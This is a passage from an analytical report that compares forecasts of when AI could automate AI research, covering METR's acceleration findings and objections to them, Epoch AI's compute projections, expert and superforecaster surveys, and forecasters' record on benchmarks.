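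Some recent evidence supports a fast rise in AI research taste. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" in research taste on tasks with checkable outcomes. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that in August, partly because of this work, Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 in the simulation's units. Kokotajlo was already using 3. The P-Zero results are the closest the forecasts have to a direct measurement of taste, but they don't cover decisions whose results are still unknown, such as which new research programme to fund.

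*TastyBench* tests whether models can predict which approaches will prove valuable before anyone tries them, and it found little earlier work to build on. It ranks research papers by how quickly they gather citations. Citations accumulate over years and are easy to count, but a paper can also attract them because its topic is fashionable.

*Research is exploration* gives a reason to doubt that taste rises steadily. On this account, researchers acquire taste by running experiments and learning from the results, and it loses value as the field moves on. Training an AI on every textbook and on interviews with experts would give it a limited, one-time boost. It would then need new experiments to keep its taste current, and nobody knows how fast the old knowledge goes out of date.

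This could also favour AI, because a model that runs thousands of small experiments might update its research taste faster than a person who runs ten. If the lessons carry over to large experiments, faster automation would improve taste as well as execution. Otherwise, the company would need expensive training runs to gain much of that experience.

### Objections to the November update

Karthik Tadepalli had written an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but less than two weeks after the update he argued that people had reacted too strongly. According to *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive should give them more compute for experiments. Using a formula of Greenblatt's, he calculates that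 if experiment compute grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast, with no increase in uplift.

He also doubts that AI speeds up researchers enough to explain the acceleration. He calculates that if AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to giving up its best models. This follows if multiplying researchers' speed by some factor is worth as much as multiplying their number by the square of that factor. Working seven times as fast would then be worth having 49 times as many researchers, and losing 98% leaves one in 50.

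When OpenAI asked its staff a question of this kind, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of headcount to keep the newest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. By the same rule, that implies a speed-up of √(1 / 0.6), or about 1.3, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be somewhat larger. The survey measures the gain over an earlier AI, so it understates the gain over having none, and OpenAI's researchers may have benefited less than Anthropic's. Even so, asking people what they would trade seems a better way to get an estimate than asking them for a speed-up multiple.

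Naam reports a compatible result from economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that increased spending and other inputs could explain much of Anthropic's acceleration but left open how much came from AI.

These objections weaken the filtered simulation most, because it depends on AI having caused the acceleration. They weaken the straight-line extrapolation less, because it requires only that the recent pace continue. However, a company cannot keep increasing experiment compute above trend for as long as it might keep benefiting from better AI.

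Tadepalli's remaining argument applies mainly to superintelligence. Even if AI research speeds up, a Superhuman AI Researcher might not soon master every other profession, because some may need data that an AI company cannot produce itself. An AI could therefore replace AI researchers on the November schedule and still be far from replacing experts in other fields. Tadepalli also finds it plausible that hard-to-check tasks are a bottleneck, but says he has not studied this enough to take a firm position.

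Zvi's view in *Quickly, There's No Time* is closer to that of the forecasters. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but unless there is a slowdown, he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028.

### Limits on compute and data

These forecasts also depend on continued growth in compute. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, finds that this growth can probably continue until 2030. Training compute for the largest models has grown four to five times a year since 2010. On that trend, the leading models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times as much compute as the leading models at the time of the report. Each would need several gigawatts of power and chips costing about $200 billion.

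Epoch AI sees no single obstacle that would clearly prevent this. High-quality human-written text may become scarce, but developers can also use images, video and synthetic data, including data that models generate during reasoning training. Specialised data could still be a bottleneck in some fields.

Chip supply may limit the growth of training runs soon after 2030. The compute used in the largest runs is growing 4.5 times a year, while the total capacity of leading AI chips is growing 2.3 times a year. Runs could grow faster than the supply because a single run used only about 2.5% of existing capacity. If both trends continue and runs don't get longer, one run would need every leading AI chip in the world after about five and a half years.

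If training compute grew only as fast as the chip supply, progress would slow but not stop. If software efficiency triples each year, effective compute would grow about 7-fold a year instead of 13.5-fold. If the number of time-horizon doublings per year is proportional to the logarithm of that growth factor, the doubling time would lengthen from four months to 5.4, and AI would reach a one-year horizon in about June 2030 instead of May 2029. Having less compute for experiments could also slow the improvement in software.

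Epoch AI is more cautious about what all this compute would achieve. It treats benchmark trends as a minimum forecast for tasks on which models are already improving, and calls the arrival of general intelligence fundamentally uncertain. Some skills may not improve with scale, and some may need new algorithms, and nobody can predict when those will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of autonomously proving a substantial new theorem, which had not yet improved much with scaling when it wrote the report. The mathematical results of 2026 have largely made that example out of date, although Lean had made those proofs easy to check.

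### Pauses and regulation

The AI Futures forecasts give dates for AI progress without a deliberate slowdown. This was unclear before August 2026, because the supporting material suggested that the forecasters adjusted for possible slowdowns, while some of them explicitly assumed there would be none. They then agreed to forecast progress as fast as was technically feasible, so forecasts made before then are not perfectly comparable with later ones.

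This makes the forecasts more useful to people deciding whether to slow down, but the actual dates could be later. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they do not think companies are on track to make a Superhuman AI Researcher safe. Epoch AI lists tight regulation and a loss of investor confidence among the most credible reasons AI development might fall below its current trend.

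Proposals to control the pace of AI development were gaining attention by the end of 2026. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that Amodei had published a second essay on the subject, with a five-part plan for legislation. OpenAI suggested tracking how well its pretrained models predict text as one measure of how fast the field was moving, but neither proposal is an agreed limit.

A slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones. If progress ran at half speed from the start of 2027, the one-year time horizon expected in May 2029 would arrive in late 2031, while a Superhuman AI Researcher expected in September 2027 would arrive around mid-2028. A slowdown beginning in 2027 would have to cut progress to about a sixth of its expected pace to delay the Superhuman AI Researcher until the end of 2030.

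## Surveys, forecasting panels and individual forecasts

Trend forecasts depend on which quantity the forecaster extrapolates. Surveys instead ask people for a date or a probability, so respondents can account for hard-to-check work however they think best. Their answers differ by decades, partly because the questions describe very different milestones.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

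The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round held between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

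The institute's definition of AGI is very demanding. The AI must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.

The word "every" makes a big difference. If there were 100 such occupations and AI had an independent 99% chance of mastering each by a certain date, it would have only a 37% chance of mastering them all. Progress in one occupation usually makes progress in others more likely, so the real effect is smaller. Still, one profession that AI was slow to master could delay AGI until long after AI had replaced an AI company's programmers.

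The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the experts' conditional forecasts by 80% gives rough overall chances:

- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The experts' overall probability of AGI passes 50% some time after 2050 and is presumably well below 20% by the end of 2030.

The same people expect much faster progress in coding. The median expert thought that by 2030 AI would complete 80% of METR's software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. Even the superforecasters' date now looks late. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The horizon would need about 1.4 more doublings to reach eight hours, which at four to seven months per doubling would happen between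 autumn 2026 and early 2027.

### Tasks and occupations in the AI Impacts survey

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people and, in separate questions, when they will be able to automate every occupation. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all of that year's questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022, so new wording probably doesn't explain the change in the answers.

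The table gives the years by which respondents saw a 50% chance. The 2022 and 2023 figures for occupations come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The others come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey.

| When researchers answered | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
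| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

In the latest survey, researchers predicted that machines would be able to do every occupation 56 years after they could do every task. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. If a change of wording can move the forecast by half a century, the survey is weak evidence about whether a particular milestone will arrive before 2030.

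The medians also leave out a lot of uncertainty. In 2023, researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, though their median date was 2047.

AI Impacts emailed its latest survey invitation to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. Staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because the survey invited people who had published at major conferences or in a major journal, and those companies now publish less there. The answers were 21 months old when the results came out in September 2026, and they predated most of the progress in coding agents.

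In a more recent but much smaller online survey, the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers directly about the new-paradigm view. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that in the survey, held in October 2026, about 52% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19% thought current methods were enough, and 26% thought they might be.

But 66% also said that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. Together with the 52% who said it needed a breakthrough, that makes 118%, so at least 18% of respondents gave both answers. Some of them may think the breakthrough has already happened. Others may expect one soon, in which case they share the sceptics' view of current methods but expect AGI sooner. Cybernews defined AGI more loosely than the Forecasting Research Institute, requiring only the level of a well-trained person across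 a wide range of intellectual tasks.

### Forecasts about AI research itself

Some individuals have made forecasts that are closer to the milestones for engineers and researchers:

| Who, and when | What the AI must do | Forecast | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy, October 2025 | Work like an employee or intern one would hire | About a decade | Made before the coding agents of late 2025 |
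| Cotra, January 2026 | Do all AI research, including having the ideas, with no people | 10% by the end of 2026 | Called too high by some other forecasters; she reaffirmed it in February |
| Greenblatt, early 2026 | Do AI research so well that losing all the human staff would slow it by only about 5% | 26% by the end of 2028 | Mostly ignores aggressive government action to slow AI |
| Greenblatt, early 2026 | Reach parity in AI research | 30% by the end of 2028; median early 2031 | Same |
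| Clark, May 2026 | Build its own successor with no human involved | Over 60% by the end of 2028 | Needs no radical new ideas, but could be slow without them |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Work as an automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A company target, with no probability attached |

Clark's probability is more than twice Greenblatt's for the same date, but they may disagree less than this suggests. A system that built its successor at half the pace of a human team would pass Clark's test but fail Greenblatt's. Clark thinks AI can already automate much of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but says in his newsletter that it is not yet clear how much of the research it can automate. Within a year or two, he expects a first demonstration of an AI system building its successor, using a model less capable than the best ones.

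Even one forecaster's dates can differ by years depending on the milestone. In Greenblatt's Redwood Research post, his median date for Top-Expert-Dominating AI is about three and a half years later than his median for research parity, but he expects a typical gap of only about 1.75 years if parity arrives before 2035. Each milestone has some chance of taking a very long time, and these possible delays add up, which pushes the later median back. Subtracting one median from the other therefore overstates how long the second step is likely to take.

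He also describes his numbers as unstable. After GPT-5's release, he wrote in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that full automation of AI research within three years looked about half as likely as he had thought at the start of 2025. By early 2026 he had nearly doubled his estimate of the chance that it would happen by the end of 2028. He made that estimate about half a year before METR's assessment of Anthropic.

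OpenAI's March 2028 target is harder to interpret, because a target can reflect ambition as much as expectation. The company did say it had met its earlier target, an automated research intern by September 2026, but it judged this by its own measurements.

Karpathy has at least partly changed his mind since estimating that it would take a decade. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recounts that Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025. Two months later, after trying newer coding agents, Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. His reversal was about programming, and he gave no new date for AI that could do an employee's whole job.

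Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, points out that these agents improved without any visible progress on continual learning or the other abilities that sceptics had said were missing. He attributes the improvement to scaling and RL. That counts against forecasts that useful coding agents would need a breakthrough. But he thinks long, messy parts of AI research could lag behind software engineering by many years.

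### The record on benchmarks

Panels of forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published these forecasts, GPT-5.2 had scored 33%. A reader commented that this meant 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models had solved three between them, so the advance was smaller than the scores suggest.

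The institute found the same pattern in older forecasts for tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. The forecasts were furthest off on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

People who follow AI closely have made similar mistakes. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. Within weeks, METR's estimate for the best model rose from about five hours to about 12. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her forecast already felt much too conservative and raised it to more than 100 hours. Nobody can score the new forecast cleanly, because METR's tasks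 no longer measure the best models reliably.

Greenblatt likewise underestimated how large a project agents could complete when the tests were good.

### The record on real work

All these errors were underestimates of what companies could achieve on tasks whose results are fairly easy to check, which is where training works best. They aren't evidence that the same forecasters are underestimating AI's judgement.

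Forecasts of AI's effect on useful work have been both too high and too low. Experts expected AI to speed up the developers in METR's first trial, but it slowed them down. The *AI 2027* forecasters at first expected AI to speed up researchers much sooner than it did, then underestimated the acceleration they inferred from METR's work at Anthropic. Their later error is the best evidence that forecasters can underestimate AI's effect on real research, though people still supplied much of the judgement.

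Anthropic predicted AGI by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt replied that he expected this prediction to be clearly wrong by mid-2027. He expected instead that AI would make research engineering about twice as fast by early 2027. He also thought it would usually succeed at tasks that take a full day for an AI company's engineer who is fairly new to them.

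In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed about 46% of its research tasks that take two to four hours. Someone new to those tasks might need most of a day, so Greenblatt's forecast could turn out to be roughly right. AI exceeded his forecast on large projects with good tests, but it has not clearly done so on this more ordinary work.

Forecasters' views of what benchmarks measure should affect how much they revise a forecast after a surprising result. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people who expect machines to outperform humans at every task before 2030 tend to predict faster benchmark progress. But a forecaster can expect rapid benchmark progress and still give a late date for that milestone. Epoch AI says a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil is that Erdil thinks benchmarks reveal less about how close AI is to human ability. A high score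 should therefore change Lifland's date more than Erdil's.

### Which research tasks seemed hardest in 2024

In interviews from August 2024 for *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight AI researchers and engineers which parts of their work AI could take over. All eight expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. Their reasons included AI's unreliability and its difficulty with novel ideas and open-ended planning.

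| Part of the work | What the interviews suggested in 2024 | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code for experiments | Easier to automate | Agents did all the engineering in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues |
| Monitoring training runs | Easier to automate | In ResearchGym, an agent failed to notice for more than ten minutes that a job had stalled |
| Making code more efficient | Unclear | Claude's speedup on Anthropic's training-code task rose from about 3 times to 52 times |
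| Detailed planning of experiments | Unclear | Kirgis and colleagues' agents had reasonable first ideas but tested them poorly |
| Choosing research directions | Harder to automate | People still set OpenAI's research priorities |
| Analysing results | Harder to automate | One of Kirgis and colleagues' agents drew a sweeping negative conclusion from a few failed approaches |

The interviewees were generally better at ranking the tasks than at predicting the pace of progress. Two who were extremely optimistic for the time expected agents to implement experiments from plain-language descriptions within five years, but agents were doing this within about two years. At the other extreme, one researcher called a 20–50% productivity gain an extremely optimistic upper limit, while Kwa's central estimate for Anthropic in mid-2026 was about 150%.

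The ranking matches what sceptics would expect, because the tasks that Owen lists as harder to automate are also hard to check. These tasks take up little of a researcher's time but largely determine whether a project succeeds, so AI could take over most of the hours and still leave the most important decisions to people. But the sample is only eight people, and they were asked about the five years to August 2029. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures forecasters expect, all eight will have been wrong about which work AI would leave to people.
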